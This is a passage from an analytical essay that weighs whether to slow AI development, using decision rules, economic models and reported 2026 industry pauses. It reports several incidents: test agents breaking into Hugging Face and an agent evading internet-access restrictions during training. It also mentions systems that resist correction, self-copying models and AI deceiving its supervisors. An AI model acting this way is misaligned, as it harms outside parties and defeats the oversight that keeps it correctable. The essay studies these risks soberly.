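Two older rules don't use probabilities. One is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald helped make famous. It means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −1,000 for going ahead and −400 for slowing down, so the maximin choice is to slow down.

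Under minimax regret, a rule Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice in hindsight. Slowing down has a regret of 4 if AI turns out to be safe, while going ahead has a regret of 600 if AI turns out to be dangerous. Someone following this rule would therefore also slow down.

If these rules are sound, the middle reading is wrong about this table, because a person who knows nothing about *p* still has a reason to slow down. But maximin has a serious weakness. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone with a dull, badly paid job in New York who is offered an excellent job in Chicago, but would have to take a flight that might crash. Under maximin, she should stay in New York, however safe the plane is and however good the job, because the rule takes no account of how likely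 the worst outcome is, even when people know.

Maximin also depends on how the table describes the danger. A result of −400 could mean a smaller disaster from which people later recover. It could also be an average. Suppose that slowing down prevents the catastrophe completely in 60% of the cases where AI is dangerous and does nothing in the other 40%. Counting a prevented catastrophe as 0, the average is

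0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1,000) = −400

The worst outcome of slowing down is then −1,000, so the two options tie under maximin. Slowing down is still the better option under minimax regret. If AI is dangerous and slowing down would have worked, a person who went ahead has a regret of 1,000. If slowing down would have failed, she has no regret, because both options end equally badly.

### Adding a state in which delay is the disaster

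Cowen would object that the table leaves out the danger of forgoing more intelligence. He could add a third state, in which an engineered plague appears and only advanced AI could produce a cure in time.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | Delay is the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going ahead | 10 | −1,000 | 10 |
| Slowing down | 6 | −400 | −1,000 |

The worst outcome is now −1,000 for both options, so they tie under maximin. The largest regret from going ahead is still 600, but the largest regret from slowing down has risen from 4 to 1,010, so going ahead is now the better option under minimax regret. These results changed only because the person making the table added a column for another possibility, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

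Someone worried about AI can also add a column, for a fourth state in which AI keeps people alive in great misery. If going ahead yields −10,000 in that state and slowing down yields −4,000, slowing down is the better option under maximin. It is also better under minimax regret, because the largest regret from going ahead becomes 6,000. Someone who knew nothing about AI could not decide which of these columns to include, so the two rules would give her no stable answer.

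The size of each number matters as well. Suppose that slowing down would completely remove the danger from AI, so that it yields 6 whether AI is safe or dangerous. Delay can still be a disaster in the third state. The largest regret would then be 1,006 for going ahead and 1,010 for slowing down. The choice between two policies that could each lead to catastrophe would depend on a difference of 4, and nobody can estimate such stakes to within half a percent.

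Minimax regret has another odd feature that affects the choice between slowing down and stopping. The next table includes a third option, and in it delay is a smaller disaster if people have only slowed down.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | Delay is the disaster | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going ahead | 10 | −1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Slowing down | 6 | −400 | −700 | 710 |
| Stopping | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | 1,010 |

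Slowing down has the smallest maximum regret, so the rule chooses it. But if stopping weren't on the list, the maximum regret from going ahead would be only 600, and the rule would choose going ahead. Including stopping, which the rule ranks last, therefore reverses the choice between the other two. This would be a strange way to make policy, since governments could change the answer by adding or removing proposals that nobody intends to adopt.

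Expected value copes better with extra columns, because an unlikely state has little weight. In the earlier table with two options and three states, let *q* be the probability that delay is the disaster. Going ahead is then better when

4 + 1,006*q* > 604*p*

The break-even value of *p* rises from 0.7% to about 2.3% if *q* is 1%, and to about 9% if *q* is 5%. For larger values of *q*, slowing down is better only if AI is at least about 1.7 times as likely to be dangerous as delay is to be disastrous.

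Comparing the danger from AI with the danger from delay is easier than estimating *p* alone. A person may be unable to say whether the danger from AI is 1% or 30% and still be fairly sure that it is several times greater, or several times smaller, than the danger from delay. Similarly, if one of two unfamiliar bridges has visible cracks, a planner can compare their safety without knowing the exact chance that either will collapse. But she needs evidence about both bridges, and claims that delay is dangerous need evidence as much as claims that AI is dangerous do.

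### The precautionary principle

People who urge caution about new technologies often appeal to the precautionary principle. One of its best-known versions is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

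Applied to AI, this version would rule out the argument that development should go ahead until scientists are sure of the danger. It would not require anyone to slow down. A government would still have to show that slowing down was cost-effective, which would require at least a rough idea of the risk and of how much a delay would reduce it.

Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require people to avoid any activity that might cause serious harm, even if nobody can show that it will. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objected that the strong principle forbids everything, because precautions carry risks too. Keeping a new drug off the market until long trials are over protects people from side effects, but patients who need the drug may die in the meantime. The principle seems to give guidance only because people notice one of the dangers and overlook the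 other. Similarly, the strong principle forbids only going ahead when the table lacks the third column, but forbids slowing down as well once that column is included.

In 2002, Neil Manson compared the precautionary principle with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Critics of the wager reply that some other god might reward disbelief. Manson argued similarly that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid a precaution that might itself cause a catastrophe.

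Sunstein still defended a narrower anti-catastrophe principle for cases in which the worst outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can reliably say how probable they are. In those cases, people may give special attention to the worst case, as maximin does, provided they also consider the precaution's downsides, including any grave risks it creates. Since AI seems to meet both conditions, the principle gives some support to slowing down, but only if delay is much less dangerous than AI.

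In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted stricter conditions from John Rawls. He would use maximin only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. He added that the outcomes must be realistic, which is meant to exclude invented gods and plagues.

AI probably doesn't meet all of Gardiner's conditions. Cowen cares a great deal about the possible gains, which he calls immense, and someone dying of a disease that AI might cure would probably agree. Slowing down also doesn't secure an acceptable minimum, since it can lead to −400 even in the two-state table. Stopping would secure 0 in that table, so the conditions fit a lasting halt better than the temporary pause that the open letter proposed. But a halt secures nothing unless it holds everywhere, and people also have to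 be confident that doing without AI isn't a realistic route to disaster.

The principle is most useful against the opposite mistake, which is to call a danger too uncertain to act on, as if uncertainty reduced the expected loss to nothing. Sunstein's and Gardiner's versions both rule this out, but they require some judgement about which dangers are realistic. The middle reading holds only if the danger from AI isn't realistic, or if the danger from delay is just as realistic.

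### Tiny chances of vast losses

Critics of the case for slowing down also object that it would let tiny probabilities govern everything. In the two-state table the break-even probability is 0.7%, but it falls as the stakes rise. If a catastrophe counts as −1,000,000 and slowing down again avoids 60% of the loss, the break-even probability is

4 / (4 + 600,000) ≈ 0.0007%

This is about 1 in 150,000. With large enough stakes, any probability above zero would be enough. In 2007 Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a case he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside this world to kill an unimaginably large number of people. His story is almost certainly false, but he can always name a number so large that the expected loss from refusing exceeds five dollars. Few people think his victim should pay.

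Cowen's 2006 paper comes close to this problem. He suggested that civilisation may have a "lexical" value compared with dogs' legs, meaning that no number of unbroken legs could be worth as much as a civilisation. Applying that priority to probabilities would require giving up any amount of a smaller good for the slightest improvement in civilisation's chances. Cowen saw this danger and noted that a value can have absolute priority in a direct comparison without having it when only probabilities are at stake.

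His expectations about the future also limit the stakes. Some people who worry about extinction count the trillions who might live if humanity settled other galaxies. On Conversations with Tyler, he said he expected about 10 billion people to live on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years, and thought humanity would never leave the galaxy. If "centuries" means five hundred years and a life lasts 80 years, extinction now would prevent about 60 billion future lives. That loss is huge, but far smaller than those in Pascal's mugging. Lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would still save about 60 million future lives in expectation.

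One remedy for the mugging is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a danger such men didn't worry about. But whether a danger is below the threshold depends on how people divide it up. Suppose each car journey carries a 1 in 10 million chance of death. A driver could ignore the risk on every trip and never wear a seat belt, although over 50,000 trips her chance of dying would be about 0.5%. A government that looked at AI one model or one month at a time could make the same mistake.

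The objection to relying on tiny probabilities doesn't apply to most published estimates of the risk from AI. Aschenbrenner's 5% is five hundred times Buffon's threshold, and even the median superforecaster's 0.38% is 38 times the threshold. People routinely insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. An opponent who argues that these estimates are too high is disputing the forecasts and can no longer make this objection.

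Nobody has established the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, but that doesn't show the probability is tiny. Before a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York began operating in 2000, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the surface of the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, which is positive evidence that the danger was very small. Toby Ord and two colleagues pointed out in 2010 that even a good argument of this kind may contain an error. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, people can't rely on its conclusion that the risk is 1 in a billion. AI has no comparable natural experiment, so a very small estimate would need even more support.

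The objection is stronger against a slowdown that achieves very little. The decision depends on how much slowing down would change the chance of catastrophe, and that change may be tiny even if the chance is large. The two-state table assumes that slowing down avoids 60% of the loss if AI is dangerous, which is generous. The next table keeps the downside of slowing down at 4 and varies how much of the loss it avoids.

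| Share of the loss that slowing down avoids | Break-even probability that AI is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 28.6% |

Aschenbrenner's 5% would justify a slowdown that avoids a tenth of the loss, but not one that has the same downsides and avoids only a hundredth. Even Alexander's 33% would barely justify the second slowdown. Mowshowitz expected the six-month pause to slow progress very little, so by these figures he needed either a high estimate of the danger or a low estimate of the downsides to justify it, unless its value as practice in coordination was enough.

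## Whether standing still or waiting is an option

In an essay that The Free Press titled *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), Cowen answers readers who wouldn't board a plane without knowing if it could land. He replies, in effect, that nobody can stay on the ground. He would rather ask what people gain from the uncertainty: "do we at least get something for our trouble?"

Mowshowitz replied that he wouldn't board a plane with even a 90% chance of landing safely, and that if told he would have to fly eventually, he would work on making planes safer. Since both men think the plane will leave at some point, Cowen has to show either that nobody can delay it or that a delay would do too little good to justify it.

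### Stopping AI and slowing it down

Even if nobody can stop AI, it doesn't follow that nobody can slow it down, though people often draw that conclusion. Aschenbrenner recalls similar reasoning at the start of the Covid pandemic. By his account, the German health minister thought around 8 March 2020 that there was no need to act because the virus was nothing to worry about. About two days later, the minister thought there was no point in acting because its spread was inevitable. The spread was inevitable in a sense, but delaying it saved lives because scientists used the time to develop vaccines, and people who first caught the virus after being offered one were much less likely to die of it.

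Most of Cowen's evidence in 2023 was about stopping AI. He doubted that countries could cooperate on AI when they couldn't revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or end the war in Ukraine. These failures are good evidence against a worldwide ban, but a company can delay a training run without a treaty, and a government can restrict the supply of chips. Aschenbrenner, who thinks it is too late to stop AI, praises American controls on AI chip exports to China. Those controls make sense only if governments can affect how fast somebody develops AI.

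### What waiting is worth

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a new technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, it yields 100 a period for two periods. If it is dangerous, it causes an irreversible loss of 1,000. A government can adopt it now, or wait one period and then decide.

- Adopt now: 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 80
- Wait and learn the truth: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90
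- Wait and learn nothing: adopting would then be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so the government turns the technology down and gets 0

If the government has a chance *L* of learning the truth while it waits, waiting is worth 90*L*, which is more than 80 only if *L* is above 8/9, or about 89%. So someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of disaster can still reasonably prefer not to wait. The result changes quickly with the size of the danger.

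| Chance of danger | Value of adopting now | Value of waiting and learning | Chance of learning that makes waiting better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 140 | 95 | None is high enough |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | Above 89% |
| 12% | 56 | 88 | Above 64% |
| 15% | 20 | 85 | Above 24% |

When the danger is above about 17%, adopting now has negative expected value, so any chance of learning makes waiting better. Someone whose credence ranges from 5% to 15% can't tell from this table whether to wait.

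Mowshowitz's reply about the plane depends on a different benefit of waiting, that people can use the time to repair the plane. Suppose that waiting teaches the government nothing but gives engineers time to make the technology safer. Waiting is then better only if they reduce the danger from 10% to below about 1.8%. The reduction must be this large because one period's delay in this example gives up half of all the benefits. If the technology lasts for 50 periods, they need only reduce the danger to below about 8.5%. A longer-lasting technology doesn't help the case for inspection in the same way, because the government still needs a 90% chance of learning the truth with 50 periods. AI's benefits could last for generations, so the case for delaying it depends more on how much safer engineers could make it than on what inspectors could learn.

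### What people can learn before building

Cowen thinks people can't make AI safer until they have seen more progress, and Aschenbrenner partly agrees. In 2023 Aschenbrenner thought alignment research was going so badly that extra time would hardly help, and he expected later models to be useful for the engineering. He suggested that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, might have been the best thing ever to happen to AI safety, because people invest in solving a problem once they have seen how powerful the technology is.

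Researchers can still learn a lot from existing systems. For instance, they discovered emergent misalignment by experimenting on existing models, and they can plant a fault in a model to check whether auditors find it. But neither these experiments nor waiting can show how a system will behave once it is capable enough to resist correction. Building such a system would show this, but it would mean taking the risk that the test was supposed to measure.

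Cowen's point therefore supports building AI in small steps and studying each system before starting the next. That would be slower than letting companies set their own pace, unless they already leave enough time to do this.

Even testing an AI system can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI learned something important about its systems before releasing them, but the test harmed another company.

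### How fast economists would adopt AI

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman study how quickly a society should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. In their model, a planner decides when each sector of the economy should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time. The sectors using the new technology then suffer damage in proportion to how good the technology has become, and some of them can't switch back.

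Each year without a disaster makes the planner more optimistic. If *μ* is her credence that a disaster is coming, and *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, then

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, *μ*, the planner's credence that there will be a disaster, starts at 20%. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to cover lesser harms. A disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average, so the planner's credence falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40. They also assume that the yearly damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and that half the sectors using the technology couldn't give it up.

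In the model, the planner should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once she is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. No sector should switch for roughly the first 18 of those years, partly because of the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one.

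If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years, because a better technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Rapid growth also means that a short delay loses a smaller share of the benefits, since most of them lie in the distant future. With future output discounted at 4% a year, missing the first year of a benefit that grows by 2.6% a year loses 1.4% of its total value, compared with only 0.2% for one that grows by 3.8%. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

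The model is better evidence for the general argument than for a timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. If its harms appear only in use, the planner learns nothing in years when nobody uses it. They grant that early adoption might speed up learning, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors. Their planner also has no foreign rival, and she decides when to use a technology, not whether companies should train a more powerful one. In the model, sectors that never adopted the technology carry on as before after a disaster, which wouldn't be true of an existential catastrophe.

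In the simpler model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones estimates that an American values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so the 10% gain is worth the risk. But as people get richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption. In the model, they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

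When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Economists often use logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. On that assumption, people should use AI for 40 years and become 55 times as rich, accepting a chance of extinction of

1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33%

If the value of extra consumption falls faster (a risk aversion of 2, in economists' terms), they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should never start, because the danger is as bad as losing 12% of consumption.

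In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting if AI only raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and if it also halves the death rate.

| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives justify taking much more existential risk than higher incomes do, because someone who is already rich gains little from more consumption but a lot from another hundred years of life. If AI only raises incomes and risk aversion is 2, the experts' median estimate of 3% in the 2022 tournament is low enough to justify using AI, while Aschenbrenner's 5% is slightly too high. If AI also halves the death rate, both figures are well below the highest acceptable risk.

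Jones compares using AI with never using it. A 5% risk might be worth taking if the only alternative were to do without AI forever, but not if five years of work could reduce the risk to 2%. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until safety work has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results. In the corrected version, some pause is best in certain cases.

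### Lives lost by waiting

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths, or about 0.75% of the people now alive. To prevent more deaths than that among people now alive, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI could prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 points.

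Even the lower figure may be too high for a short pause in training. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article on AI and the economic future, points out that earlier inventions such as electricity took decades to transform the economy. Progress also depends on the tasks that machines can't yet do. For example, someone who has to wait for a clinical trial gains little from a system that designs drugs faster. Hospitals can also keep learning to use the systems they have while developers pause work on more powerful ones. Jones grants that nobody knows where automating intelligence will lead. He also discloses that he joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as an employee on 30 June 2026, after finishing the paper.

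In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a much stronger case for haste. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If these people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would give them 1,400 if it went well, then even a 97% chance that it killed everyone immediately would leave their remaining life expectancy slightly higher, at 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years.

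Bostrom's simplest model gives the same threshold of 97%, but he doesn't call that risk acceptable. His fuller models allow for progress in safety and for the possibility that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. In these models, accepting a high risk is still often the best choice. Under many assumptions, he finds it best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. During the pause, researchers could study the actual system, but it might also escape.

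In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that he left out the perspective of someone trying to minimise existential risk. Counting future people makes delay much easier to justify. Cowen's expectations about the future imply about 60 billion future lives. If those count equally, a year's delay that causes 60 million deaths is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points, compared with 0.75 if only people alive today count. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, rejects the case for haste even though he is 58 and might gain from a cure for ageing. He is more worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

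Delay would also postpone AI's help against other existential risks. Judging by forecasts from the 2022 tournament, this loss would be small. The median expert put the risk from AI at 3% and the risk from all causes at 6%. Subtracting one from the other is crude, but it leaves about 3% over 78 years for everything else, or 0.04% a year. Even if AI could remove all those other risks as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would add only 0.04 percentage points to the total risk. AI might also increase the other risks. Aschenbrenner imagines AI equivalent to 100 million top researchers helping somebody build a biological weapon.

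### The race with China

Mowshowitz illustrated the worry about a Chinese lead with numbers that he explicitly didn't endorse. In one example, there is a 50% chance that everyone dies if America builds AGI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it. In another, the chance is 50% either way, but the future is totalitarian if China builds it and people survive.

The first pair of figures still doesn't show that America should hurry. Suppose a slower American effort would carry a risk of 30%, and let *r* be the chance that slowing down lets China build AGI first. Slowing down is then safer if

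0.30(1 − *r*) + 0.75*r* < 0.50

which is true when *r* is below about 44%. If slowing down reduced the American risk only to 45%, *r* would have to be below about 17%. To decide, people therefore need to know how likely China is to overtake and how much safer a slower American effort would be, as well as how much worse a Chinese system would be. Cowen's post supports only the last of these, and only briefly.

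Aschenbrenner takes the Chinese threat at least as seriously as Cowen does, and he thinks the country that leads in AI may be able to dominate the world. But he treats America's lead as a limited amount of time that it can use once, when safety work most requires it. He also warns that spies will try to steal trained models, as they once tried to steal nuclear secrets. If they succeed, faster American progress will speed up China's too. Better security would let America slow down at less risk.

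Jones is more doubtful about an agreement to halt AI development. He argues that arms control in the 1980s was stable because both superpowers kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by secretly building more. An agreement to stop developing AI would be less stable because each year's better chips and algorithms would make it easier to break. Jones cites an estimate that better algorithms alone make the same computing power about 2.5 times as effective each year. At that rate, if research on algorithms continued during a halt, a country that secretly broke the agreement after two years would need less than a sixth of the computing power it would have needed at the start.

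Ord is more hopeful. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, he told Wiblin (2026) that America and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. He thinks sceptics are wrong to assume that the danger will stay abstract, because governments will be able to see it in existing systems if progress is gradual. He also pointed out that people have solved awkward verification problems before, for instance by sawing weapons in half in view of the other side's spy planes. Spy planes can't detect the deletion of a program, so an agreement on AI would probably have to cover data centres and chips. His argument is also weaker if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, because the leader could then gain years on its rivals within months.

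### Aschenbrenner's third course

Aschenbrenner modelled his alternative on the response to Covid. People argued then about how much to lock down, although a vaccine could reduce both infections and the need for restrictions. His equivalent of the vaccine was a set of billion-dollar alignment projects that would recruit the world's best machine-learning researchers.

Aschenbrenner wanted independent auditors to test each powerful model before its release. If they found no catastrophic risk, the company could release the model. If they found that it could help build biological weapons, or copy itself and survive on the internet, the company would hold it back until it passed safety checks. He wanted companies to agree to this voluntarily at first, because he distrusted the officials who would write the rules. There is some evidence that legal uncertainty can discourage useful work. Gans (2024)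 cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

In 2023, Aschenbrenner opposed a six-month pause. He thought that companies would spend it preparing a bigger training run, so progress would jump afterwards, and that alignment researchers weren't ready to use the time well. He also feared that pausing over models that weren't yet dangerous would make people less willing to accept a pause later. But he thought a pause might be justified after an AI disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks, or once auditors found credible evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

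*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from what the United States effectively spent to fight Covid. Jones values an American life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years' average consumption. Even large spending to reduce the risk could therefore be worthwhile. Jones's proposal answers Cowen well because it doesn't require anyone to stop the technology, and because money can buy some of the safety that delay would otherwise have to provide.

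But the proposal depends on auditors noticing the danger in time and on companies obeying them when a rival is close behind. It also places the main check before release, whereas the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during testing.

### The pauses and agreements of 2026

Events in 2023 supported Cowen's view that the pause would go nowhere. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* found no discernible pause after the open letter, even though Acemoglu was among its signatories.

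Pethokoukis (2026) supports continued progress in AI and had doubted that governments would do much to delay it or that companies would hold back on their own. But by August 2026, in *FP! Week In Review #43*, he thought a deliberate slowdown was worth considering. He mentioned the attack on Hugging Face, local opposition to data centres, and a letter in which more than a thousand people in the industry asked Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier". He also wondered whether forecasters already expected a slowdown, which would explain why their dates for AGI kept moving later despite rapid progress.

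Companies then slowed some of their own work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

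OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. This time the pause also covered other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had also dropped plans to release its next model in October.

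These pauses show that a leading company can slow down while it has rivals, but they are weaker evidence that an industry can slow down for long. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, six days after resuming its largest training run. Each company also chose its own pause and could decide when to end it. The pauses were closer to what Aschenbrenner had in mind than to the open letter's proposal, because the companies paused to fix specific failures.

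Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate its pace in an essay published on 12 September. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that Meta had delayed a model.

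On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord has no legal force. It could make Aschenbrenner's kind of auditing more common, but it doesn't commit anyone to slowing down, and Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

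America and China also agreed to talk, with plans for a continuing dialogue and a channel to discuss AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The next exchange is due by November. This is more cooperation than Cowen thought possible in 2023, but it doesn't limit either country's AI development. Chinese companies kept working during the American pauses. DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, three days after OpenAI announced its first pause, Bloomberg reported in *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8* (August 2026).

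Cowen still holds this view. In The Free Press in August 2026, he wrote that when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, he answered "Not much". His main evidence was that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash, so a financial crash needn't end progress in AI either. That is a good reason to doubt that bankruptcies would stop the technology, but it has little bearing on whether companies or governments could slow it by choosing to hold back. He also granted that the exact speed of progress will vary with economic and political circumstances, which is compatible with a deliberate slowdown.

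## Who must supply the evidence, and of what kind

A person can accept that ignorance doesn't make AI safe and still oppose slowing it down. She can argue that anyone who wants the state to restrict other people must first show there is a danger, and that those worried about AI haven't done so. This position is easier to defend than Cowen's original post because it requires no prediction. Cowen was already moving towards it in May 2023, when he argued on EconTalk that the danger was far from certain.

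Governments rarely wait for certainty before restricting something, so the dispute is about how much evidence is enough and who has to produce it. The answer varies by activity. Since 1938, American drug makers have had to show regulators that a new drug is safe before selling it, whereas a government that wants to stop a newspaper from printing a story has to justify doing so. Cowen in effect places the burden on those who would restrict AI, as with publishing, while the open letter placed it more on developers, as with drugs.

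### Cowen's request for a model

On EconTalk, Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people whether anyone had a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end. For Covid and climate change, he said, there are models that people can inspect, argue about and test against data. He had not found such a model for AI after about twenty years of discussion, and he invited those worried about AI to join the discourse of science.

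Some models did exist. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the danger into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. In his scenario, by 2070 people can build AI systems that plan and act with advanced abilities (65%) and have strong incentives to do so (80%). Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%). Some misaligned systems seek power in very harmful ways (65%), they permanently disempower humanity (40%), and this is an existential catastrophe (95%).

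0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry for a 2022 essay contest, Bates calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI. He also argued that averages mislead when the steps are very uncertain. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The average risk is 12.5%, but there is a 50% chance the true risk is below 1% and a one in eight chance it is 73%. Someone who has to decide today on expected value should use the 12.5%, but the spread shows how much she could gain by finding out more about each step.

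These models don't give Cowen what he asked for, because their inputs are personal judgements. The economists' models of AI risk don't either. Jones assumes a level of danger and works out what to do about it, as do Acemoglu and Lensman. One forum user built a simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at supervising them. The user says Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

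Cowen's request is reasonable if he wants people who worry about AI to state their assumptions. A critic can say which of Carlsmith's six numbers he rejects, and Cowen could have done so. But if he means that nobody should act until data confirm a model of extinction, no one could ever satisfy him. Climate scientists could test their models against a century of temperature records, but there is no comparable record of machines more capable than people.

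### Narayanan and Kapoor on extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the case more fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, though not to making such forecasts as an academic exercise, because they think the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race, an official who stops a company from releasing a model owes people a reason, especially if the company and its users bear most of the burden.

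In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or their own judgement.

Estimating from past cases works well for car insurance, where estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts. Tetlock has defended the method even for events that look unique. Greece leaving the euro, for instance, would have been one of many failed negotiations, or one of many withdrawals from international agreements. But Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution don't show whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The enormous gap between the answers from Alexander's two reference classes supports their view.

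Theory can replace past cases when the process is physical. No one has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact must be to throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Nothing similar exists for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computation AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this much shakier. These estimates also don't address loss of control.

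That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation, for example that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

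Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on other questions would show whose judgement to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If they forecast separate sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which was better. The second forecaster's mistakes add only about 0.01³/3, or a third of a millionth, to her average score, and luck affects the average far more.

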